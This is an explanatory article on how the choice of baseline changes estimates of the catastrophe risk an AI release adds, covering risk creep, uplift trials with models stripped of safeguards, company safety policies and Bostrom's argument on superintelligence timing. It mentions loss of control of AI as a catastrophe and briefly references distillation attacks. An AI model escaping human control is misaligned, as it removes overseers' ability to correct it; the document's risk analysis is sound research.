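# Choosing the baseline for measuring how much catastrophe risk an AI system adds

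## Why added risk depends on the comparison world

The added risk of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the amount by which its release raises the probability of a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, a cyberattack that cripples critical infrastructure, or the loss of human control over AI. An analyst calculates it by taking the probability of catastrophe if the developer releases the system and subtracting the probability in some other world, real or hypothetical, called the baseline. AI companies call the same quantity "marginal risk" in their safety frameworks, which set out the conditions for releasing a model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with absolute risk, the total probability of catastrophe if the system is released.

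AI developers have no common baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models among the options. Some older industries leave less room for choice. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which sets the existing state of the art as the baseline and requires a new system to be no more dangerous.

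### Added risk and the limits on it

Over a stated period, the definition is:

added risk = P(catastrophe | release) − P(catastrophe | baseline)

Both probabilities have to cover the same period. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a shorter period captures a smaller share of the total risk and so calls for a stricter limit. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators measure it per reactor-year. For AI, a one-year period would fit the business calendar but would miss an attack by a group that may take several years to build a biological weapon. The period also changes the baseline. If a rival plans to ship a comparable system in eighteen months, the baseline includes that system in a ten-year forecast but not in a one-year forecast.

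The difference has to be in percentage points because a ratio can mislead. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill so many more people. In a hypothetical example, a 5% rise takes a 2% risk to 2.1% and a 0.002% risk to 0.0021%, so the first increase is a thousand times the second.

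Limits based on ratios have two more faults. First, they allow more added risk when the baseline risk is higher. To use invented numbers again, adding half a percentage point is a 25% increase on a baseline risk of 2% but only a 2.5% increase on a baseline of 20%, so a rule against increases of more than 10% would block the release in the safer world and allow it in the more dangerous one. Second, ratios don't work when the baseline risk is zero. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk of a given harm without language models and then adds what the models contribute, but it makes an exception for loss of control, which has no such baseline. A world without AI has no risk of losing control of AI, so the ratio is undefined, but the difference can still be used and equals the absolute risk.

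One reason to subtract a baseline is that many of the hazards are older than AI. Criminals attacked computer networks before language models existed, so it would be odd to attribute all of their attacks to a new model. Williams and colleagues also give a practical reason: catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, which makes their total probability very hard to estimate, but a comparison can be informative even when the totals are uncertain.

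Koessler and colleagues use the term risk threshold for a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Neither limit involves subtracting a baseline. For AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the added risk where AI worsens an existing hazard, but they note that it is unclear whether the baseline should include today's AI systems, whether those include the company's own earlier systems, and how to treat systems that competitors have yet to release.

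They also want thresholds to inform decisions about release without settling them. AI has little history of accidents to learn from, researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail, and a threshold gives a company a motive to produce low estimates. If the company can also pick its own baseline, it can get a low number more easily by choosing a favorable one, without biasing any of its estimates.

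### Four baselines and one system

Four candidates cover most of the disagreement.

- In the no-deployment baseline, people have neither this system nor any other of its kind. Analysts often approximate it with the tools of a fixed past date, such as those of 2023.
- The status quo baseline is a forecast of what happens if the developer withholds this system and everything else goes on as expected. Other companies' releases are part of the forecast.
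- In the competitor baseline, people use a named rival's system in place of this one, whether that system is already out or about to be. At least six companies' frameworks referred to some comparison of this kind as of October 2025, by the count of Williams and colleagues.
- In the coordinated-pause baseline, this developer and its rivals all hold back for a stated period. No company can bring that world about alone.

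Suppose a developer estimates a 6.0% probability of catastrophe over the next ten years if it releases its new system, and the limit on added risk is 1 percentage point. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Baseline | Risk in the baseline world | Added risk | Within a 1-point limit? | Highest absolute risk the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 2.0% | 4.0 points | No | 3.0% |
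| Status quo | 5.5% | 0.5 points | Yes | 6.5% |
| Competitor | 5.9% | 0.1 points | Yes | 6.9% |
| Coordinated pause that holds | 3.0% | 3.0 points | No | 4.0% |

The system and its 6.0% risk are the same in every row. It passes under two baselines and fails under two because a limit on added risk is in effect a limit on absolute risk that rises and falls with the baseline, as the last column shows. A regulator who announces "no more than 1 point" without naming a baseline could be setting an absolute limit anywhere from 3.0% to 6.9%.

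The rows are compatible. The 4.0 points in the first row, measured against the no-deployment baseline, combine the 0.5 points added by releasing this system into the expected world with the 3.5-point difference between that world and one with no such systems. Someone who uses the status quo baseline measures only the 0.5 points and takes the other 3.5 as given.

The 5.5% and 5.9% figures differ because the forecast allows for the chance that the rival's system comes late, reaches fewer people, or never comes at all, while the competitor baseline assumes that system is in use. The pause leaves more risk than the no-deployment world because older systems stay in use and the developers go back to work when the pause ends.

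### The world nobody observes

The subtraction compares the ten years after the developer releases the system with the same ten years if it withholds the system. Once the developer decides, only one of these worlds can be observed. The no-deployment and pause worlds are even more remote, because the developer's decision alone cannot produce either of them.

Medical researchers face the same problem with each patient, who either takes a drug or does not. They address it by giving the drug to some patients and not to others, then comparing the averages. Releasing an AI system affects the whole world, so there is no second group to compare. Even in the world they do observe, people can see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. With the invented numbers above, ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 94% after release and 94.5% on the expected course,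 so someone who lived through those years would learn almost nothing about which estimate was right.

Researchers can estimate parts of the comparison world. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that those on biological and cyber risks typically use internet search as the comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* builds its baseline from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and has experts review the result. But a task in a study covers far less than a decade of world events, and past frequencies come from a world that has since changed. Researchers still have to combine these estimates into a model that predicts what would happen with and without the AI system.

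The most formal proposal for doing this comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It describes a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety, and the guarantee rests on three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions lead to outcomes, including the uncertainty about them.
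- The safety specification is a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they may be.
- The verifier is the procedure that produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that handles orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The verifier has to show that the risk from any sequence stays below a conservative bound. This guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

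A limit on added risk would go into the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to contain causal counterfactual queries, which are questions about what would have happened had something been different, and added risk is a question of that form. Writing P<sub>m</sub> for a probability according to world model m, the 1-point limit becomes:

P<sub>m</sub>(catastrophe | release) − P<sub>m</sub>(catastrophe | baseline) ≤ 0.01

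In their formal definition, a specification assigns each pairing of a system's behaviour with a world model a value between 0 and 1. A difference between two probabilities can range from −1 to 1, so the specification would have to rescale the difference or return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

More of the added work is in building the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, so if the specification includes a baseline, the model must also describe the baseline world, down to what rival companies would release in it. A verifier can't choose the baseline either. With the invented numbers, it could correctly prove that the system meets the limit against the status quo and exceeds it against the no-deployment world. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the risk criteria in a specification should ideally come from collective deliberation.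 The baseline should be part of the same deliberation, because it affects the verdict at least as much as the number 0.01 does.

### Predicting and judging

People use baselines to predict what a decision changes and to judge whether the decision is acceptable. Because a single baseline often serves both purposes, it is easy to miss that the two can require different baselines.

An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines harm using two separate conditions, following *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). First, what actually happened, rather than some alternative event, must have caused a worse outcome rather than a better one. Second, the actual outcome must fall below a "default" level of well-being, which whoever builds the model has to set. For example, if a customer leaves no tip, the waiter is poorer than he would have been with one, in any country.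 Beckers and colleagues find it plausible to say that the customer harmed him in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The causal comparison is the same in both cases, and only the default differs. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and think reasonable people can disagree about it.

Another of their cases shows that an action can harm people even when the measured difference is zero. A military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp that may belong to rebels, who are about to kill everyone in a nearby refugee camp. It bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. The rebels would have killed them all anyway, so the bombing didn't change how many survived, yet it seems plain that the drone harmed them. An AI release could fit the same pattern. If one company's system causes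 a catastrophe that a rival's system would have caused a month later, the release added nothing to the ten-year probability, even though it caused the catastrophe. Added risk is therefore a poor measure of who is responsible, because it measures only what a decision changes.

Philosophers met the same ambiguity in work on coercion. A threat makes its target worse off than some baseline, and an offer does not. In 1969, Robert Nozick took this baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, each of those words has a predictive sense and a moral one. In Nozick's own example, a slave owner who beats a slave regularly proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer relative to what the slave can predict, but a threat relative to how anyone ought to treat him.

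Under the status quo baseline, withholding the system in the invented example lowers the risk by 0.5 points, whatever one thinks of the other companies. But 5.5% may not be a fit standard for judging the release, because much of that risk comes from those companies' conduct. Koessler and colleagues worry that if the baseline includes forecasts of rivals' systems, each company may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

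When the two senses diverge, Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient of the proposal prefers. For AI, the recipients would presumably be the people exposed to the risk, who might well pick the world with 2.0% from the four in the example, at least if they cared only about safety. But preference alone is a weak standard. According to the encyclopedia's entry, workers might prefer to be paid for no work, but that preference doesn't make it coercive to threaten them with dismissal for shirking. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* is the usual starting point for later work, instead compares the recipient's position with the one he ought to be in, which often depends on his rights. A moral baseline for AI would likewise need an account of how much risk developers may impose on people who never agreed to it.

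## Comparing with a world that lacks such a system

The strongest argument for the no-deployment baseline is that it stays the same as AI advances. Developers release new systems every few months, and a comparison with the systems already on the market leaves out whatever risk those systems added. The no-deployment baseline includes that risk too, regardless of which developer added it.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two types of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline has no modern AI systems, which may mean the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it shifts whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which type they use. The name "pre-AI" is a little imprecise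 for a 2023 baseline, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year. Measuring added risk against 2023 technology therefore leaves out whatever risk that year's models had already added.

### How small increases add up

As a made-up example, suppose the risk of catastrophe over some period starts at 2% and the limit on added risk is 1 percentage point. Companies then release 20 systems one after another, and each raises the risk by 0.5 percentage points compared with the world just before its release.

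| Release | Total risk afterwards | Added risk, moving baseline | Added risk, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2nd | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 3rd | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 10th | 7.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 20th | 12.0% | 0.5 points | 10.0 points |

Every release passes against the moving baseline, but the second release exactly reaches the limit against the fixed baseline and the third exceeds it. A regulator who enforced the limit against the fixed baseline would hold the total at 3%, while using the moving baseline would let it reach 12%.

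The moving figures aren't wrong. Each release starts from the risk that the last one left behind, so the 20 differences add up to the full increase:

(P<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>0</sub>) + (P<sub>2</sub> − P<sub>1</sub>) + … + (P<sub>20</sub> − P<sub>19</sub>) = P<sub>20</sub> − P<sub>0</sub> = 10 points

In principle, someone could add up the increases, but they would need a figure from every company for every release, and the errors would add up too. If developers underestimated each of the 20 increases by 0.2 points, the total would be 4 points too low. Worse, a test too coarse to detect a 0.5-point increase would miss all 20. With a fixed baseline, the difference in risk grows with each release until even a coarse test can detect it.

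The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this "risk creep" in its 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. It adds that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. Williams and colleagues raise a similar "boiling frog" worry about companies that match their rivals' safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, asks developers to judge whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial by comparing it with appropriate base cases without AI. It treats comparison with existing models as a slippery slope.

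Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, be more transparent about the factors that contribute to risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The third recommendation is the most demanding, because developers would have to act on a total risk that no single developer produced.

### Fixed dates in company policy

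Of the six companies whose frameworks the Frontier Model Forum described in June 2025, only Anthropic used a baseline with a fixed date, 2023. It used that baseline to assess its models before safeguards were applied, but it could consider other developers' conduct when deciding which safeguards to require. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared their models with tools that were already available.

The 2023 date still appears in a footnote to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. One of the policy's thresholds concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. The footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world where people have access only to the best AI models of 2023.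 Without a fixed date, the threshold could stop working once any available model could replace the specialist. A team would then no longer need to recruit one, so no later model could cross the threshold.

The same policy uses a second comparison of this kind in its threshold for the automation of AI research. One way to cross the threshold is for AI capabilities to advance at double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, and double the rate it would otherwise expect, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI development by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

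Other Anthropic documents from the same summer and autumn use different baselines. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August 2026, describes significant uplift as giving a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else. On a natural reading, "anywhere else" includes other companies' current models. In *Threat intelligence report September 2026*, which covers real cases of misuse, uplift means how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it. Within about three months, Anthropic had measured uplift against the models of 2023, everything now available, and no AI at all, so readers can't apply a finding of "significant uplift" in one of these documents to another.

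### Risk models that begin without AI

Two papers that the organization SaferAI published in December 2025 apply the no-deployment baseline to whole attack scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the method, in which an analyst picks a scenario and breaks its risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The analyst first estimates these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. The analyst then chooses indicators, such as benchmark scores, and experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score. Finally, a simulation draws many values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution of possible damage.

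Small changes in the factors can produce a large change in the result. Take 10 attackers who each make 5 attempts a year, with a 4% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $2 million a year. Now suppose AI raises these figures to 12 attackers, 6 attempts, 5% and $1.1 million. The expected damage is $3.96 million, nearly double, although no factor rose by more than a quarter. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

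The simulation gives a distribution of annual damage as well as an average, so it can also give the probability that damage in a year exceeds some amount. If that amount is large enough to count as a catastrophe, the added risk is the probability with AI minus the probability without it.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine types of cyberattack, including ransomware and infrastructure disruption. They took the no-AI values from threat intelligence and historical cases. For one scenario, nine experts estimated the effect of AI in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The team also used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates at scale, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

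The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were even higher for a hypothetical AI system that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks the team used. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

The size of the increase is much less certain. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as how many attackers there would be. The simulated experts tended to give lower estimates than the humans for those quantities and for total risk, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, so the finding that most scenarios got worse is more useful than any of the multiples.

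In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the factors in such models affect each other. The number of attacks could rise sharply if attacks became very profitable, while defenders who were losing a lot of money would improve their defenses. An estimate that treats each factor separately can miss both effects, and because they work in opposite directions, it isn't clear whether the total would be too high or too low.

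*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes a related procedure that adds AI in stages. The analyst starts with historical data on a process, replaces the data for one or more steps with figures for AI, and finally does this for every step where AI is feasible. Comparing the versions shows which steps account for the change.

### Randomized trials

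In an uplift trial, a control group without the AI system represents the no-deployment world on a small scale. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven companies that had reported such a trial by mid-2025. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Groups this small can reveal only large effects, and people who write a better plan may still be unable to carry it out.

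*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

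The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results show no sign of uplift, but nine successes are too few to rule it out. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the control group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

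They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results across all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. The AI group also did better on intermediate steps, with a larger share of its members than of the other group reaching 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

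Shortly before the trial, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. The trial included models from the Opus 4 series, and its interval doesn't rule out such help either.

The figure of 1.42 is now dated. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its newer model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. This was a developer's assessment, not a randomized trial, and it concerned better-equipped people than the novices in the 2025 study. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

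The risk added by an uplift of 1.42 depends on how much of the baseline risk comes from novices. Suppose they account for 0.2 percentage points, an invented figure, and that this contribution rises in proportion to their success in the laboratory. An uplift of 1.42 would then add 0.08 points. The top of the interval would add 0.32 points, and the bottom would subtract 0.05. The assumption of proportionality is doubtful, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. The trial also could not measure whether AI changes the number of people who try.

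### Keeping the reference world realistic

The Frontier Model Forum objects that a baseline fixed at a past date ignores how threats change over time, in some cases for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk was 2.0% in 2023 and is 6.0% now, but that cheaper laboratory equipment would have raised it to 2.6% without any new AI. Comparing the present with 2023 gives 4.0 percentage points of added risk, including 0.6 that have nothing to do with AI. Research on the side effects of AI agents has found a similar fault in the starting-state baseline, which compares the world with how it was before the agent acted.

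The remedy is to hold AI at its 2023 level and let everything else change. Anthropic's footnote can be read this way, since it limits only which AI models people can use and does not mention other technology. In the example, the baseline becomes 2.6% and the added risk 3.4 percentage points. But this baseline is harder to estimate, because the analyst has to describe a present day in which AI stopped improving in 2023. If AI helped design the cheaper equipment, some of the 0.6 points should be counted as added risk again, and it is hard to say how much.

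Recent records of cyberattacks include attacks by people who used AI, so an analyst who wants to know the attack rate without AI has to use older records or try to remove AI's contribution from newer ones. In trials, it is hard to keep AI away from the control group. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines, and barred participants from posting on forums or sending messages. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

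More widespread AI use in the control group would hide part of the effect. Suppose 30% of people succeed at a task with AI and 20% without it. If half of the control group secretly uses AI, 25% of that group will succeed, and the measured difference will fall from 10 points to 5. Firewalls also can't erase what people have already learned from AI or remove AI-written pages from the web. Researchers could give the control group an old model instead of none, since some models from 2023 are available to download and run. That would match a 2023 baseline better than an internet-only group does, but people would still have what they've already learned from AI.

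### Risks that began with AI

For loss of control, the baseline is zero, so the added risk equals the absolute risk. The analyst has to estimate it without earlier cases to count or a control group to recruit.

Even so, zero is a better baseline here than a moving one. Suppose existing systems already create a 3% risk of loss of control, and a new one raises it to 3.5%. A post-AI baseline treats the 3% as background, in the same way as it would treat crime or disease, although AI developers created all of it. The no-deployment baseline keeps the full 3.5% in view. (These percentages are invented.)

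### One developer and the combined risk

The most serious objection is that this baseline is unfair to later developers. In the example of 20 releases, the third developer fails the test because the first two used up the whole allowance, even though its system adds the same risk as each of theirs. Withholding its system would prevent 0.5 points of risk, so the third developer can reasonably object to a report that puts its added risk at 1.5.

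However, a company can't always identify its own share. In another invented example, five companies each offer a system that would add 3 points of risk on its own. All five together also add 3 points, because an attacker needs only one. Withdrawing any one system would leave the risk unchanged, so each company could truthfully say its system adds no risk, given the other four. The 3 points appear only in a comparison with a world that lacks all five systems.

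The fixed figure therefore works better as a limit on the whole industry than as a test for a single release. Someone would still have to divide the allowed risk among developers, and no company can do that for its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a static standard could handicap a developer whose competitors take fewer precautions, and that developers may be unable to sustain one without industry-wide or international rules. Anthropic's policy has changed in line with this concern. In earlier versions, the company committed to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever others did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

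## Comparing with the expected course of events

A developer deciding whether to release a system can choose only between what happens if it releases the system and what happens if it doesn't. Its competitors' systems exist in either case. Supporters of the status quo baseline therefore judge the decision by the difference between those two futures, since the decision changes nothing else.

Any baseline other than the expected course of events can favor the more dangerous option. Suppose the probability of catastrophe over ten years is 6.5% if the developer withholds a new system and 6.0% if it releases it, perhaps because customers would switch from a less secure rival. (The probabilities of catastrophe in this section are invented unless attributed to a named source.) Measured against a no-deployment world with a 2.0% risk, the release adds 4.0 points and fails a 1-point limit. A regulator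 who blocked it for that reason would leave the risk at 6.5% instead of lowering it to 6.0%. Measured against the expected course of events without the release, the added risk is −0.5 points, which correctly shows that release is safer.

The status quo baseline is also fairer to latecomers, though it lets small increases pile up from one release to the next.

### The "no action" baseline in US regulation

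US agencies follow the same rule when they estimate the benefits and costs of a regulation. Circular A-4, the guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), normally calls for a "no action" baseline, which is a forecast of the world if the agency does not adopt the regulation. Both the original 2003 circular and its November 2023 revision use this baseline. In January 2025, Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

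"No action" means only that the agency does not act. The forecast still has to account for market changes and other regulators' actions, just as a forecast for AI has to include other companies' releases. Under the 2003 text, agencies should consider reporting results against more than one baseline when several are reasonable and the choice makes a large difference.

It also makes an exception when much of a rule restates what a statute already requires. The agency should then compare the rule with the world before the statute. Otherwise the agency could leave the costs of those requirements out of its analysis by saying that the statute would have imposed them anyway. AI developers can similarly claim that other developers' systems would have created the same risk anyway, but the status quo baseline has no such exception.

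### Hazards that AI may reduce

The expected course of events includes pandemics and wars, and an AI system might make some of them less likely. The table gives an example, with each catastrophe counted once under its main cause.

| Main cause of catastrophe | Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 1.2% | 0.7% | −0.5 points |
| War between major powers | 0.8% | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
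| Misuse or loss of control of AI | 3.5% | 3.8% | +0.3 points |
| Total | 5.5% | 5.2% | −0.3 points |

An analyst who looked only at AI hazards would report 0.3 points of added risk and miss that the release makes a catastrophe less likely overall.

If a developer accounts for rivals' systems when estimating the harm its release adds, it must also account for them when estimating the benefits. For example, if a rival would have offered an equally good tool for designing vaccines four months later, the release adds only four months of protection.

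Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* follows this principle by describing the benefits the company provides beyond those of the industry as a whole, such as making safety practices cheap enough for competitors to adopt and informing governments about risks. Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", but it supported the claimed benefits with examples and did not estimate how much they lowered the probability of catastrophe. It expected to rely on these benefits more if the risks from its models rose, which would make the lack of estimates more important.

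### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a far-reaching argument of this kind about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because without superintelligence about 170,000 people will go on dying each day and humanity will still face other threats to its survival. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which anyone who declines to play is safe.

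His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have 40 more years on average if nobody launches it. A successful launch would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch, with probability x, would kill everyone at once. Launching therefore raises average life expectancy if:

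(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is so high because success would bring such long lives. If success raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

A second model allows for waiting while researchers make the technology safer. People die during the wait, so waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is high enough and falls fast enough. For illustration, if the initial risk is 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about eight months. If the initial risk is 50% instead, the best wait is about nine years. In more elaborate versions, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

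Bostrom counts years of life, so deaths from old age weigh heavily against waiting, whereas added risk counts only catastrophes. A launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone would pass his first test but exceed any ordinary limit on catastrophe risk. That test also compares launching with never launching, which a single company cannot ensure because another could launch later. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls the timing, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

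The most disputed assumption is that only people now alive count. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter questioned the central place the paper gave this view. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not argue that it is the correct view or the one he would endorse all things considered. The assumption matters a lot because a catastrophe would also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best if they reduce extinction risk and future people count.

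The 40-year figure is also open to question. If medicine raised life expectancy to 200 years without superintelligence, the 97% limit would fall to 86%. If medicine raised it to 1,400 years, the limit would be zero, unless superintelligence also made life better. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against aging could justify a much longer wait, but he does not estimate how likely one is.

Some opponents of superintelligence could accept Bostrom's formula and still reject the launch. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, regard disaster as almost certain. If they put its probability above 97%, Bostrom's first model also favors not launching.

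### When rivals react to the release

To use the status quo baseline, an analyst has to forecast what rivals will do if the developer withholds its system. Their current plans may be a poor guide, because they may have made those plans expecting the release.

In the example with four baselines, the added risk against the status quo was 0.5 percentage points, the difference between 6.0% and 5.5%. That figure is right if rivals would move at the same speed with or without the release. But if the release speeds rivals up, withholding it would lead to a risk of 4.6%, and the added risk is 1.4 points. The extra 0.9 points come from rivals' systems, but they count toward this release because that risk wouldn't have arisen without it.

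Under a 1-point limit, the system passes if rivals don't react and fails if they do. An analyst who thinks there is a 40% chance that they react would estimate the average risk of withholding at 5.14% and the added risk at 0.86 points. The added risk reaches the limit when that chance is about 56%. Whether the system passes can therefore depend more on how rivals behave than on what engineers can learn by testing it.

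Withholding a system could also increase the risk, for instance by leaving customers and revenue to a less careful company. An analyst has to consider reactions in both directions.

Anthropic described several ways it may speed up other developers in the section on "acceleration dynamics" in its February report. Rivals could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (distillation), or study Anthropic's models to learn how to improve their own. Anthropic's commercial success could attract investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computing power could lead suppliers to build more. Rivals may therefore reach dangerous capabilities sooner without comparable safeguards.

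Anthropic said it wasn't obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it could also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or bring powerful AI before computing hardware becomes more plentiful. Anthropic called these effects hard to quantify but "meaningful caveats" to its finding that risks were low.

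The marginal risk that Anthropic reports does not include these effects. Anthropic defines it as the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. This definition takes the other systems as given, even if Anthropic helped to bring them about. In the example above, it would leave out the 0.9 points.

According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* added that other developers use Claude in their own AI work, despite a ban in Anthropic's terms of service, and that Anthropic's internal research spreads to those developers. Mowshowitz suggests that companies also push harder when they are behind, and he thinks this is having a large influence on OpenAI.

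People who favor different policies agree that distillation matters. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that distillation lets foreign developers close a gap that US export controls are meant to preserve. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mechanism to argue for slowing American companies down. Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal, so they would slow down too.

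None of this evidence shows how large the reactions are. Anthropic has little to gain from admitting that it speeds up less careful rivals, which makes the admission more credible. Its warning about distillation is less neutral, because it also supports the company's case for export controls.

The August report also revealed that Anthropic was internally using a more capable system, called Model 2, which it did not plan to release. Mowshowitz mentions concern about accelerating others as one possible reason for withholding it. But Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that the company was not broadly slowing development. On a test of diagnosing past research problems at Anthropic, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A withheld system can therefore still speed up AI research inside the company. Any such speedup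 happens with or without a release, so comparing release with withholding leaves out the risk it creates.

### How much time a delay buys

In late 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Michael Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, gives the dates as November to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

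The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. The forecasters compare when capabilities would arrive with the delay and without it, and take the median of a wide range of outcomes. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

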